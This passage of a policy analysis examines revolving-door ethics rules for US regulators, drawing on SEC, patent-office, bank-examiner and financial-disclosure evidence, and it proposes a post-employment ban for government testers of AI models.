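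The Environmental Protection Agency, the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration had no significant cluster. Agencies with one were more likely to have the power to issue rules without White House review and to file lawsuits on their own. They attracted an average of about $9.6 million a year in lobbying, compared with $6.6 million for the others, and the industries that lobbied them paid better. The Department of Commerce is on the list, but the data end before the department set up the body that became CAISI, and the study treats many of its bureaus separately.

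### An official who declines a raise

Suppose an SEC lawyer earned $172,000 in 2021 and was offered a promotion that paid $180,000. She expects to stay for two more years, so turning it down would cost her $16,000, ignoring tax and pension. A law firm would pay her $350,000 in her first year if she could contact the SEC, but $300,000 if she couldn't. Accepting the promotion would therefore cost her $50,000 if she later joined the firm.

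She is better off declining the promotion if her chance of leaving for the firm is above 32 percent, the point at which the expected cost of the promotion (0.32 × $50,000) equals the $16,000 cost of declining it. If she thinks she has an even chance of joining the firm, the promotion has an expected cost of $25,000, so she should decline. The $8,000 a year she would give up is well within the range estimated for the SEC, but twice the most that staff at the Internal Revenue Service seem willing to give up.

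Kalmenovitz and colleagues express the same choice as a formula for an official who is indifferent between crossing the line and staying below it:

*largest sacrifice ÷ salary line = λθτ ÷ (r − μ)*

The paper's figures for the SEC are in parentheses. λ is the chance of leaving in a given year (11.8 percent), θ is the value of the outside job relative to the government one (2.8), and τ is the fraction of later earnings lost to the ban (2.9 percent). The discount rate, r, measures how much less future money is worth than present money (10 percent), and μ is the yearly growth in pay (1.8 percent). The result is 11.7 percent of the line, or about $21,600.

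This nearly matches the $22,000 in the table, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the researchers chose θ to fit the observed cluster. At the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, θ is 0.1, which would mean that bank regulators value an outside job at a tenth of their present one. Although θ includes reluctance to leave public service as well as the pay gap, a value that low suggests that the formula leaves something out.

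### Why the clusters look deliberate

The SEC provides the best evidence that officials are responding to the ban. OGE granted the agency a hardship exemption for its staff from 2003, which expired in April 2014 after the SEC asked OGE to end it. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found no cluster of salaries below the line from 2003 to 2013 and a clear one from 2014 to 2021.

They found a similar response to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which ordered new financial regulations after the banking crisis. At the 25 agencies that wrote them, employees became 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to have salaries just below the line. Knowledge of the new rules presumably made these employees more valuable to companies.

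Weak performance doesn't seem to explain why people stay below the line. Those who did had received nearly 30 percent more promotions over their careers than comparable colleagues, and larger bonuses. As they approached the line, their promotions and raises slowed, but their chance of a bonus didn't change. Bonuses don't count toward the line, so they had no reason to avoid them.

People who had stayed just below the salary line were also more likely to leave government. Those who left were more than twice as likely as the average leaver to register as lobbyists, though fewer than one in 200 did. Few people would stay below the line only to register as lobbyists, so many may want to be able to contact the agency in other ways, such as representing a client in an enforcement case.

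Congressional staff behave similarly. A 2007 law imposed a one-year ban on staff who earned at least 75 percent of a member's salary. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching examined records of all congressional staff from 2001 to 2016 and found that they moved below the threshold after the law passed.

### Does the prospect of a job make officials lenient?

Kalmenovitz and colleagues tested whether the ban changed officials' work at the SEC. They compared enforcement lawyers who earned up to $5,000 above the salary line with those who earned up to $5,000 below it, in the four years before and after the exemption ended. Before 2014, the two groups were about equally likely to file an enforcement action in a given year. Afterward, the lawyers above the line, who now faced the ban, were about 35 percentage points more likely to file one than those below. They were also more likely to allege fraud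 and to bring cases that the defendant contested.

The researchers conclude that freedom to move to private work encourages leniency. However, in the simplest version of their comparison, the likelihood of filing fell by only about 2 points among lawyers above the salary line, compared with about 40 points among those below it.

Some of that fall could be due to more lawyers competing for the same cases, since the share of these lawyers below the line rose from 64 percent to 94 percent. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. But lawyers could partly choose which side of the line to be on, and those who stayed above it after 2014 may have already decided on a career at the SEC and liked bringing cases. The study adjusts for office, year and length of service, but not for lasting differences between individual lawyers.

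In a second comparison, agencies with clusters had about 15 percent fewer regulations in force than other agencies, or roughly nine fewer than the average of 60. This evidence is weaker because the comparison doesn't control for what the agencies do, and a small financial regulator may need fewer rules than an agency responsible for public health.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues then built a model to estimate what other policies would do:

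| Policy | Leniency | Supply of people willing to work in government |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year ban | Down 0.5% | Down 0.13% |
| No ban | Up 1.7% | Up 0.2% |
| Double the cost to officials of being lenient, for example through closer monitoring | Down 50% | Down 4.1% |

On these figures, the ban deters few people from joining the government, but it also achieves little because officials can avoid it by keeping their salaries below the line. Doubling the ban's length would roughly double the pay they are willing to give up to avoid it.

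The model assumes that leniency raises later pay, so it can't be used to test whether officials are lenient. It also treats the ban as costing a full year of outside earnings, even though a former official can start work at once and advise behind the scenes. The results are sensitive to such assumptions. In an earlier draft, summarized in Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, leniency rose by almost 3 percent without a ban.

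Unavoidable bans may deter more people from entering government. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2025) compared US states that, at different times, began restricting the jobs legislators could take after leaving office. After a state adopted a law, fewer new candidates ran, especially moderates and independents, and sitting legislators were less likely to leave. More elections went uncontested as a result. Unlike salaried experts, legislators can't get around a ban by turning down a promotion, though the two groups also differ in many other ways.

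### Two theories of what regulators do

Economists have two theories about how the hope of a private job affects a regulator. According to the rent-seeking or capture theory, officials go easy on companies that might hire them. According to the human capital theory, which some researchers call "regulatory schooling", officials work harder and regulate more strictly to acquire skills and show them to employers.

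In 1995, the economist Yeon-KooChe modeled how the revolving door could either improve or worsen regulation. In his model, officials can spend their time on technical expertise or on contacts within the agency, and they choose whichever future employers value more. The revolving door encourages better regulation if companies hire former officials for what they know, and worse regulation if companies hire them for access or as a reward for past favors. Che also considered a case in which employers can't observe ability and judge officials by their results. The agency then loses many of its best people, but it may still gain overall because everyone works harder while they are there.

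Some of the strongest evidence for the human capital theory comes from a study of SEC lawyers. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 of the agency's civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of them left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether it referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether it charged the chief executive personally.

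SEC lawyers who left for law firms of any kind had won higher damages than their colleagues, in cases that had damages, but were otherwise no tougher. The difference was larger for those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a typical firm, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of such experience had won 28 percent higher damages. Their cases were also about 7 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and about 7 percent more likely to include charges against the chief executive.

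By some measures, however, enforcement was weaker among lawyers who joined these specialist firms if they were based in Washington, where they had more access to senior officials, or if their new firms already employed many former SEC staff. In these cases the firm may have valued contacts more than skill.

deHaan and colleagues could only study cases that the SEC had decided to bring. A lawyer who did a company a favor by dropping an investigation would not appear in their data. A watchdog quoted in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* had no quarrel with the findings, but doubted that any single study could capture all the ways the revolving door might affect the agency.

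That limitation may explain why two studies of SEC lawyers reach different conclusions. Kalmenovitz and colleagues mainly measured whether lawyers filed cases, while deHaan and colleagues measured how hard they pressed cases already filed. A lawyer who hopes to join a defense firm could bring fewer cases and press those few hard to make a strong impression.

Evidence from banking also favors the human capital theory, though less directly. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators. They found that more people moved in both directions when enforcement was intense. They consider this inconsistent with an exchange of favors, because banks that hired regulators as a reward for leniency would be expected to hire more when enforcement was light. But the study tracks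 job moves, not decisions about particular banks. A bank in trouble with its regulator might hire a former examiner for expertise, contacts or both.

Their data also suggest possible drawbacks of a strict ban. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88 percent of the people who began working in bank regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64 percent of those who began in 2008. The best-educated left soonest. Sheila Bair, who ran the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation during the 2008 financial crisis, nevertheless called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, PBS reported.

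*Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025), a more recent study of senior officials across the federal government, found that regulators who moved between the public and private sectors issued more regulations, enforced them more strictly and handled more complex ones than colleagues who didn't. The payroll study, of which Kalmenovitz is also an author, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The results may differ because the studies make different comparisons. Able and energetic people probably regulate more and also get more job offers, so the higher activity of movers doesn't show that they regulated more because they hoped for a job.

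### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

The most detailed evidence of favoritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Inventors usually hire a law firm to deal with the patent examiner, and these firms like to recruit former examiners. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners.

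Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later employed them. The strictest test compares each examiner's decisions across firms and each firm's results across examiners, so the effect can't be explained by examiners who were generous to everyone or firms that filed better applications. In that test, the difference was still 8.5 percentage points, against an overall grant rate of 63 percent. Examiners also couldn't easily pick strong applications from a favored firm, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical field.

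An examiner might still favor a firm out of honest respect for its work and later choose to join it for the same reason. Three further results make this less likely:

- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer. These were places where they might have hoped to work but didn't.
- The effect was stronger in years when firms were hiring more examiners.
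- Examiners often took jobs near where they had studied. Those who later left for private practice had granted more patents to firms near their old university, while those who stayed at the office had not. They had chosen their universities before they saw any applications.

The favored patents also seem to have been weaker. Later patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often than others.

The one-year ban does nothing about this, because an examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000 after two years, far below the salary line. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't recommend a new ban. They warn that it could discourage talented people from becoming examiners, and that the hope of a private job may make examiners work harder even if it biases some of their decisions. Their results also don't require an explicit deal, since an examiner who only avoids annoying a possible employer would produce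 the same pattern.

### Why the results differ, and which setting is closest to AI testing

The results differ partly because SEC lawyers' work is more visible than patent examiners' work. An SEC lawsuit is public, so a lawyer who wins a large penalty gains a reputation with defense firms throughout the field, and being tough improves the lawyer's job prospects. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that few people notice apart from the firm applying, so an examiner who wants a job there may gain more by doing the firm a favor.

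Supervision also matters. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the review of examiners' decisions as mostly a "rubber stamp", whereas several lawyers usually work on an SEC case, and a court may examine it. Legal scholars Asaf Eckstein, Ziv Granov and Ariel Shillo conclude from their own data that the effects vary by agency and by the job a former official takes. They argue in *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) that the limits should vary as well.

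None of these studies covers people who test AI models, so any comparison is an inference. Of the three main settings, patent examination looks closest to AI testing. Examiners and AI testers both make technical judgments about one company's product, and outsiders may find those judgments hard to check. Private employers pay much more in both fields, and the gap is probably larger in AI. There are also far fewer frontier labs than patent law firms, so a tester who offends one lab may lose a large part of the job market.

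Other features make AI testing more like SEC litigation. Labs need people who can find dangerous flaws in models, and a government tester who finds one that a lab's own staff missed has shown that skill. Rival labs may be especially impressed, but only if they hear about the finding. So testers whose agency publishes its findings have more reason to be thorough than testers whose results go only to the lab that built the model.

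The salary line would provide little evidence about either motive. The clusters that Kalmenovitz and colleagues found measure how much officials value being able to contact their old agency. A lab that hires a tester to do technical research may not need that contact. The tester would then have no reason to turn down a raise to avoid the one-year ban, however much they hoped to work for the lab.

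## Bank examiners after the Riggs scandal: a ban on taking the job

A ban on lobbying barely affects a company that wants to hire an official for technical work. Congress addressed a similar problem in 2004 by barring some bank examiners from working for a bank they had just examined.

Bank examiners are probably the closest match in US law to the people who test AI models for the government. Both inspect one company in detail, depend on its staff for access, and learn things it keeps from competitors.

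### The lead examiner at Riggs

Riggs Bank held accounts for more than 95 percent of the foreign embassies and missions in Washington. Its regulator was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks. The OCC's lead examiner at a bank, known as the examiner-in-charge, often has an office in the bank. R. Ashley Lee held that post at Riggs from 1998 to 2002.

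During those years OCC examiners repeatedly found that Riggs had weak controls against money laundering. The bank had opened at least six accounts for Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, and helped him set up offshore companies to disguise his ownership. It hid the accounts from the OCC for two years. It also twice accepted cash deposits of $3 million for an offshore company belonging to the president of Equatorial Guinea, without asking where the money came from.

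Staff working for Senator Carl Levin set out the case against Lee in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Money Laundering and Foreign Corruption* (2004):

- In 2001, after three critical examinations, he advised his superiors against formal enforcement action because Riggs had promised to improve.
- In July 2002 he told examiners to keep their memorandum and working papers on Pinochet out of the OCC's electronic files.
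- About a month later he accepted a job at Riggs, which he started on October 3.
- In 2004 he attended meetings at which OCC staff discussed the bank's money laundering controls, without first getting clearance from the OCC's ethics office.

Under oath, Lee denied the allegation about the files. Two examiners, Joseph Boss and Lois Trojan, contradicted him in sworn statements, according to the transcript in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 108-633*. Lee replied that the Pinochet review was still under way when he withdrew from supervising Riggs on August 8, and that examiners normally file their papers at the end. Boss swore that the examiners had finished around mid-July. Lee told investigators that he had deliberately kept silent in the meetings to avoid breaking the lobbying ban. But OCC rules barred him from even attending for two years without written approval, and required OCC staff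 to keep him out, which they did not do.

Riggs' president, Lawrence Hebert, testified that the bank hired Lee because it needed someone to run its loan reviews. He said Lee knew the bank's loans well and had already announced his retirement after 34 years in government.

The Senate staff concluded that Lee had become "much too close to Riggs", but they didn't show that he had gone easy on the bank to get hired. He advised against enforcement the year before the job offer, and a committee of his superiors accepted his advice. The OCC also took no action over the Pinochet accounts in the months after he withdrew. It took its first formal enforcement action in 2003, after newspapers had begun asking about the bank. In the Los Angeles Times' *Bank, Big Oil Tied to African Payments*, an OCC spokesman admitted a general "failure of supervision" and said the agency had given Riggs "too many bites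 at the apple".

Lee withdrew from Riggs matters once the bank approached him about a job, as the conflict-of-interest rules require. Those rules would not have covered any hope he had during the previous four years that the bank would make him an offer.

In July 2004, the OCC asked the Justice Department to review Lee's conduct, Probe International (2004) reported. Riggs put him on paid leave the next month. He does not appear to have been charged. The bank paid a $25 million civil penalty in 2004 and later pleaded guilty to a crime, according to the Justice Department's *Riggs Bank Enters Guilty Plea and Will Pay $16 Million Fine*.

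### How the examiner ban works

Levin and the subcommittee's chairman, Norm Coleman, sponsored a ban that Congress passed in December 2004 as part of a large intelligence bill. *Job Provision Born of Riggs Scandal* (Day, 2004) described the ban as a response to Lee's move. Such moves were uncommon. The OCC had estimated that one or two lead examiners a year went to work for banks they oversaw.

The ban is now in 12 U.S.C. 1820(k). In *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (Federal Register, 2005), four banking agencies explained how they would apply it. The ban took effect that December.

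It applies only to a "senior examiner", who must meet all of these conditions:

1. The agency has authorized the person to examine banks.
2. The person has continuing, broad and lead responsibility for examining one particular bank or its holding company.
3. That work is a substantial part of the person's job and involves routine contact with the bank's staff.

This definition excludes many examiners, including those who lead a review of a bank's computer systems but not the overall examination, those who visit for short, periodic examinations, and those who divide their time among many banks. The agencies reasoned that these examiners were unlikely to form the kind of close relationship that worried Congress.

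The ban covers senior examiners who held that role for two or more of their last twelve months in government. The one-year wait starts when the examiner leaves the agency, even if they stopped supervising the bank earlier. In the agencies' example, an examiner leads the work at a bank from May 1 to October 1, 2005, and resigns on January 1, 2006. The examiner may not join that bank until January 2, 2007, fifteen months after last supervising it.

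During that year the former examiner may not knowingly accept pay from the bank, or from any company that controls it, as an employee, officer, director or consultant, whatever the work. Other banks may hire the examiner immediately. A sister company under the same parent may too, unless the examiner was also responsible for the parent. The examiner may also join a law or consulting firm that has the bank as a client, but may not personally work for that client.

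If someone breaks the ban, the agency must seek a civil penalty: a fine of up to $250,000, an order that removes the person from the job and bars them from the whole banking industry for up to five years, or both. The accused person has a right to a hearing. The head of the agency can waive the ban in an individual case if this "would not affect the integrity of the supervisory program". At the Federal Reserve, the chairman must make this decision in writing, under the eCFR's *Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005). The agencies said they expected to grant waivers only in special circumstances.

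If the ban had existed in 2002, Lee could not have accepted pay from Riggs until October 2003. He could still have attended the meetings in 2004, because the one-year ban would have expired. Only the longer restrictions on contact covered those meetings, so a ban on employment can't replace a ban on representation. The employment ban is easier to enforce, however, because it is much easier for an agency to find out whether a bank employs its former examiner than what they said to an official.

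### Wider coverage and one notable case

The Federal Reserve at first expected the ban to affect relatively few of its examiners. In 2016 it extended the ban to deputies, enterprise risk officers and the leaders of teams dedicated to a single bank, which raised the number of people covered from about 100 to about 250, according to the Federal Reserve Board (2016). It also barred former officers of its regional Reserve Banks from representing anyone before the Federal Reserve for a year, and barred current Reserve Bank staff from discussing official business with them during that time.

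Another safeguard covers examiners of every rank. If an examiner takes a job at a bank that he or she examined in the past twelve months, the Reserve Bank must review the examiner's working papers on that bank for signs that the prospect of the job compromised the findings. Unlike the employment ban, the review doesn't stop anyone from changing jobs, and it could detect favoritism by junior examiners whom the ban doesn't cover.

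The best-known case connected with the restriction involved the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Rohit Bansal worked as an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York until March 2014, when he had to resign for taking his work phone abroad without permission and falsifying records to hide it. Goldman hired him in July and assigned him to a team advising a bank he had examined, although his restriction notice ran until February 2015. Goldman had a copy of the notice, according to American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case*. Bansal then obtained about 35 documents from a former colleague at the New York Fed, WealthBriefing reported.

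New York State's financial regulator said Bansal's work for the client violated the restriction, according to Courthouse News. Goldman paid $50 million and admitted it had failed to supervise him. Bansal pleaded guilty to stealing confidential information, and the Federal Reserve Board (2015) permanently barred him from banking because of the theft. No agency appears to have announced a penalty under section 1820(k) for Bansal or anyone else.

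The Goldman case also shows that a ban on pay from one bank still lets a former examiner join a firm that advises that bank. Bansal could lawfully have worked at Goldman for other clients, and only Goldman's willingness to keep him off the team would have separated him from the bank he had examined.

### What the ban has achieved

The best evidence on how the ban works in practice is about compliance. The Federal Reserve's inspector general visited four of the twelve Reserve Banks for *The Board Should Finalize Guidance to Clearly Define Those Considered Senior Examiners* (2020). All four had procedures for identifying and notifying senior examiners, and the examiners interviewed seemed to understand the ban. But the Reserve Banks took different approaches to deciding who counted as a senior examiner. An internal review in 2017 had found that several Reserve Banks had trouble identifying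 team leaders. It recommended a clearer definition, which the Board had still not issued more than two years later. The Board issued revised guidance in July 2021.

None of the four Reserve Banks reported that a senior examiner took a restricted job in 2017 or 2018. This is weak evidence that the ban deters people. If the OCC's lead examiners made such moves only once or twice a year before the ban, four Reserve Banks might well have had none in two years even without it.

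The evaluation also leaves open the more important questions about recruitment, turnover and supervision. The inspector general didn't compare the number or quality of job applicants before and after the ban, or test whether covered examiners became stricter. The research on bank regulators' careers in the previous section doesn't isolate the effect of this ban, and the later recruits it covers joined during a financial crisis, which changed both the work and the job market. So there is no direct evidence that the ban drives away good examiners or that it makes examiners more independent.

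### The rule for procurement officials

Levin's staff modeled their proposal on the Procurement Integrity Act's one-year ban on accepting a contractor's pay. Maskell notes that the ban covers contracting officers, program managers, the head of a team that evaluates bids for a large contract on technical or financial grounds, and anyone who approved a payment or settled a claim of more than $10 million.

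The two bans differ mainly in when the year begins. For a procurement official, it starts with the contracting work, so an official who chooses a contractor and then spends a year on unrelated duties can resign and join that contractor the next day. A bank examiner who resigns within about ten months of handing over responsibility for a bank has to wait a full year from resignation before joining that bank.

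The two bans also use different tests of who has too much influence. The procurement ban depends on the size of a contract and the official's role in it, even if the official never had a close relationship with the company. The examiner ban depends on the relationship and doesn't require a particular decision or sum of money.

The procurement ban may already cover some people who assess AI models. If an agency buys a lab's model for more than $10 million, the person who led the technical evaluation of the bids can't accept pay from the lab for a year. The ban doesn't cover a CAISI employee who tests the same model under a voluntary agreement, because the government isn't buying anything.

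### A version for people who test AI models

A comparable rule for the leader of the government's tests at one lab might have these terms:

1. **Who it covers.** An employee who leads the testing of a particular lab's models and deals routinely with that lab's staff.
2. **How much work counts.** Two months or more in the last twelve months of government service, adding together separate tests of the same lab's models.
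3. **What it forbids.** Accepting pay from that lab, or from a company that controls it, for one year after leaving government. Pay includes shares and promises of shares.
4. **What it allows.** Working for other labs, universities and independent testing organizations, but not on projects for the lab in question.
5. **Waiver.** The head of the agency may grant one in writing and must publish the reasons.
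6. **Review.** When any tester moves to a lab whose models they recently tested, other staff check the test records and repeat a sample of the tests.

Suppose a government engineer leads the testing of one lab's models from February 1 to June 30, 2027, then works on technical standards and resigns on October 1. She spent five of her last twelve months on that testing, so she may not accept pay from that lab until October 2, 2028. A rival lab could hire her at once. If she stayed in government until mid-May 2028, only about six weeks of the testing would fall within her last twelve months, and she could join the first lab immediately.

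Adding separate tests together matters because testing a model may take weeks, whereas a lead examiner may stay with a bank for years. A tester might lead three one-month tests a year at each of four labs. Under the banking definition, she would probably not count as a senior examiner of any of them, because her examinations are short and she divides her time. If the rule adds up her tests, she has spent three months on each lab and may not join any of them.

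Banking agencies can threaten to exclude a former examiner who breaks the ban from the industry because they already have legal power over who works in banks, but CAISI has no such power over AI labs. A fine of $250,000 may not deter someone whose shares in a lab are worth far more, and the lab could offer to cover it. Penalizing a lab that knowingly hires a tester in breach of the ban would probably work better.

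The most serious objection is that a few frontier labs employ most of the specialists. A bank examiner barred from one bank can still apply to thousands of others, but a tester barred from one lab may lose a quarter of the best jobs in the field. The tester in the example would lose all of them for a year. Many qualified people could avoid the restrictions by never working for the government, which already pays them less. The state legislatures in the previous section attracted fewer new candidates after they restricted the jobs members could take on leaving, though legislators are very different from AI testers.

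A narrow rule could address part of this by barring testers only from the lab they had spent the most time testing. If a tester had an offer from that lab, the agency could pay their salary during the waiting year, which would cost little if the rule covered only a few team leaders. The rule would also rarely stop recruits from returning to the lab they came from, because the impartiality rule should normally keep them out of that lab's tests for their first year in government.

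A ban that covers only the tested lab might even improve a tester's incentives. A tester who wants to move straight into a lab would gain more by impressing the tested lab's rivals than by pleasing the tested lab. But the agency would have to give each lab a different lead tester, which a small team may not be able to do.

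## The Wall Street Journal's study of officials' filings: what public disclosure revealed

The 1978 Act's other main tool, the public disclosure report, covers what officials own while in office. Agencies normally check these reports one at a time. In October 2022, the Wall Street Journal began publishing a series based on more than 31,000 of them, filed by about 12,000 senior officials at 50 agencies between 2016 and 2021. The series won a Pulitzer Prize and is reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The Wall Street Journal*.

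More than 2,600 officials, over one in five, reported owning or trading stock in companies that were lobbying their agencies at the time. Most of these holdings were probably legal.

### How the reporters built the database

The idea came from an earlier Journal project, which found that more than 130 federal judges had heard cases involving companies whose shares they or their families owned. The new project took about ten months, according to the Reynolds Center for Business Journalism's *Data-driven investigation reveals questionable investments by thousands of Federal officials* (2024).

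Getting the reports was a large part of the work. Some agencies sent everything the reporters asked for. Others wanted a separate request form for each official but refused to say who the officials were. James Grimaldi, one of the reporters, told Federal News Network that the team had to use the Freedom of Information Act to get the names before it could fill in the forms. The Department of Homeland Security supplied no reports.

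The team then scanned the documents into a database. Filers described the same company in different ways, so Apple might appear as "AAPL" on one report and "APPL" on another. An algorithm matched nearly 1.2 million descriptions of assets and trades to a list of publicly traded companies. Finally, the reporters added lobbying records showing which agencies a company had lobbied, and as many agency decisions as they could find.

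The Journal counted a match if, for example, an official held shares in an oil company while it was lobbying the official's agency. A match doesn't mean that the official worked on anything affecting the company. Big companies lobby many agencies, so an official could be counted just for owning a popular stock. Grimaldi said it was harder to find officials who had taken part in decisions about companies whose stock they owned, though the team did find some.

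### What the forms showed

Some of the main counts were for particular agencies or types of company:

- More than 1,800 officials owned or traded shares in Facebook, Google, Apple or Amazon while the government was increasing its scrutiny of them.
- At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), nearly one in three senior officials had investments in companies that were lobbying it.
- At the Federal Trade Commission, a third of the 90 senior officials owned or traded stock in companies that were under a merger review or investigation there.
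- More than 60 officials at five agencies traded a company's stock shortly before their agency announced an enforcement action against it.

The last figure is weak evidence of insider trading, even though it sounds the most like it. Grimaldi noted that many of the decisions hardly moved the share price, since a $10 million fine is trivial for a company as large as Exxon Mobil. To prove insider trading, investigators would usually need messages between the official and whoever placed the trade.

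In May 2018, the month Michael Molina became senior adviser to the deputy head of the EPA, he reported purchases of between $16,002 and $65,000 of stock in Cheniere Energy, a natural gas exporter. Senior EPA officials were encouraging gas production at the time. Molina reported more than 100 trades in energy and mining companies in about two and a half years. He said that he and his husband neither knew about nor directed the trades, which a financial adviser had made for several dozen clients at once.

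When the EPA's ethics officials asked about the stocks, Molina's boss replied that Molina's duties were administrative and that he had no influence on policy. According to the job description the Journal obtained, Molina reviewed and coordinated sensitive documents. Nobody at the agency investigated the trades. The ethics office spent much more effort on his late paperwork, and fined him $3,200 for failing to report trades on time. He eventually paid a reduced fine of $1,067.

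In a second case, the reporters could show that officials had worked on a decision about a company whose stock they owned. In 2021 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, was choosing a main supplier of cloud computing. Its deputy chief information officer, Robert DeLuca, argued for Microsoft, according to current and former officials. He had reported between $17,003 and $80,000 of Microsoft stock at the end of 2020, so even the lowest value was above the $15,000 exemption for shares in a single company. Jyotsna Jame, who helped write the recommendation, reported between $15,001 and $50,000. A third official in the discussions was married to a Microsoft employee who owned stock options. She later recused herself from some Microsoft matters.

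Microsoft became the agency's main cloud supplier. DeLuca said a financial adviser "directs and guides my retirement investment decisions". Jame and the third official did not respond to the Journal. The reporters got the names and holdings from the disclosure reports, but they needed an internal email and interviews to show what the officials had done.

### Why most of the holdings were legal

Section 208, the conflict-of-interest law, limits what officials may work on but doesn't bar them from owning particular assets. The EPA had no stricter rule for its whole staff, so its officials could hold oil shares if they stayed out of matters that affected those shares. Some stakes were small enough to qualify for the $15,000 exemption. A similar exemption covered up to $50,000 in mutual funds focused on the affected industry, and diversified funds were exempt at any amount.

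An agency can also waive the rule. GAO's *Federal Financial Disclosure Program* counts 147 ordinary waivers in 2023, plus 353 for temporary members of advisory committees.

Some agencies set stricter limits, and a few officials broke them. Malcolm Bertoni, who ran the Food and Drug Administration's planning office, reported that he and his wife owned stock in about 70 companies on the agency's prohibited list. His lawyer said the ethics office had wrongly told him that professionally managed accounts were covered by an exception for mutual funds. The head of the National Labor Relations Board's Oakland office owned Tesla stock while her office pursued complaints against the company. The board's inspector general found that she had violated the conflict-of-interest law, but prosecutors declined the case and she received extra training. The board said she had since recused herself from Tesla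 cases.

The Reynolds Center wrote that the officials had traded "often in violation of the law". The Journal was more cautious, because ethics officials had certified that most of the people it identified were complying with the rules. That certification is weak evidence, since ethics officials usually don't know what a filer is working on and most agencies have no procedure for checking that a report is complete. The Journal discovered that an Agriculture Department official had left out large trades in corn and soybean futures, an omission he called an honest mistake. The number of actual violations is therefore unknown.

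Punishment was rare in any case. Agencies referred 55 ethics matters to the Justice Department in 2021, and prosecutors declined all but seven.

### What changed afterward

The series led to several investigations. The FDIC, the Commerce Department and the Agriculture Department referred cases to their inspectors general. The FDIC also moved DeLuca and Jame to other jobs, which it described as temporary, as Fox Business' *US agencies seek tougher rules, internal probes on stock trading* reported. In early 2023 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Pramila Jayapal asked eight inspectors general to broadly review financial conflicts at their agencies. The Campaign Legal Center had complained to four inspectors general and the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) in November 2022. The Center had apparently heard nothing by the time the two lawmakers wrote, according to Government Executive's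 *Lawmakers Want Watchdogs to Look Into Their Agencies’ Ethics Policies* (2023).

The FDIC's inspector general agreed only to a limited review of how the agency prevents conflicts of interest in its purchasing. The resulting report, *Conflicts of Interest in the Acquisition Process* (2024), found that the agency mostly relied on employees to notice their own conflicts. Members of the panels that evaluate bids had to certify that they had no conflicts, but others who helped plan or approve a purchase did not have to. The template for planning a purchase covered technical, cost and schedule risks but not conflicts of interest. The FDIC accepted all eight recommendations and planned to carry them out by August 2025.

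The Securities and Exchange Commission, which already had some of the strictest rules, announced that its employees may no longer invest in funds that specialize in the financial industry. The FDIC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission also considered new rules.

Congress did less. In September 2022, House Democrats introduced a bill that would have limited many senior officials to assets such as mutual funds and government bonds, but it stalled. Representatives Jared Golden, a Democrat, and Michael Cloud, a Republican, proposed banning senior executive-branch officials from owning or trading individual stocks. Warren's broader ethics bill, first introduced in 2018, contained a similar ban, and two senators later introduced a bipartisan one. None of these bills appears to have become law by December 2026, so the main limits on what officials may own still come from the conflict-of-interest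 law and each agency's rules.

### The database that Congress canceled

Ten years before the series, Congress ordered the government to build much of what the Journal later had to build for itself. The STOCK Act of 2012 required officials to report trades promptly and agencies to post the disclosure reports of some 28,000 senior executive-branch employees online, first on their own websites and later in a central database that anyone could search and sort.

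Groups representing senior federal employees sued to stop the posting, arguing that it would put employees and their families at risk. Congress postponed it three times and asked the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body it had chartered, to study the dangers, including identity theft and harm to national security. The academy interviewed 80 people and published its findings in March 2013.

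The academy advised Congress to suspend online posting and the open database indefinitely. Roll Call's *STOCK Act Endangers National Security, Report Says* (2013) reports that the academy compared the steady release of personal data to slowly boiling a frog, which might not notice when the heat became fatal. The academy concluded that online posting "does little to help detect conflicts", according to Inside Political Law's *Congressionally Commissioned Report Recommends Shelving Key STOCK Act Provision* (2013).

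OGE's director endorsed the advice on April 5, and the repeal became law ten days later. The repeal went further than the academy's proposal by permanently ending the requirement for most staff, as the Congressional Research Service's *The STOCK Act, Insider Trading, and Public Financial Reporting by Federal Officials* notes. The Sunlight Foundation, which campaigned for open government, called the repeal an "epic failure" and said Congress should have dealt with specific security concerns, KVPR (2013) reported. Online posting continued for members of Congress, candidates and 67 executive-branch officials, according to Roll Call's commentary *Congressional Insider Trading Revisited, but Don’t Tell Anyone* (2013), which complained that users could not search for the past month's trades.

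The safety concerns were reasonable, because an online database lets a stranger look up thousands of people's assets anonymously, whereas a written request identifies the requester. But the Journal's results count against the claim that posting filings online does little to detect conflicts. Its reporters found problems at the FDIC and the Agriculture Department that those agencies referred for investigation only after the newspaper contacted them. A public database would have spared the reporters the requests and much of the scanning, though they would still have had to find out what each official worked on.

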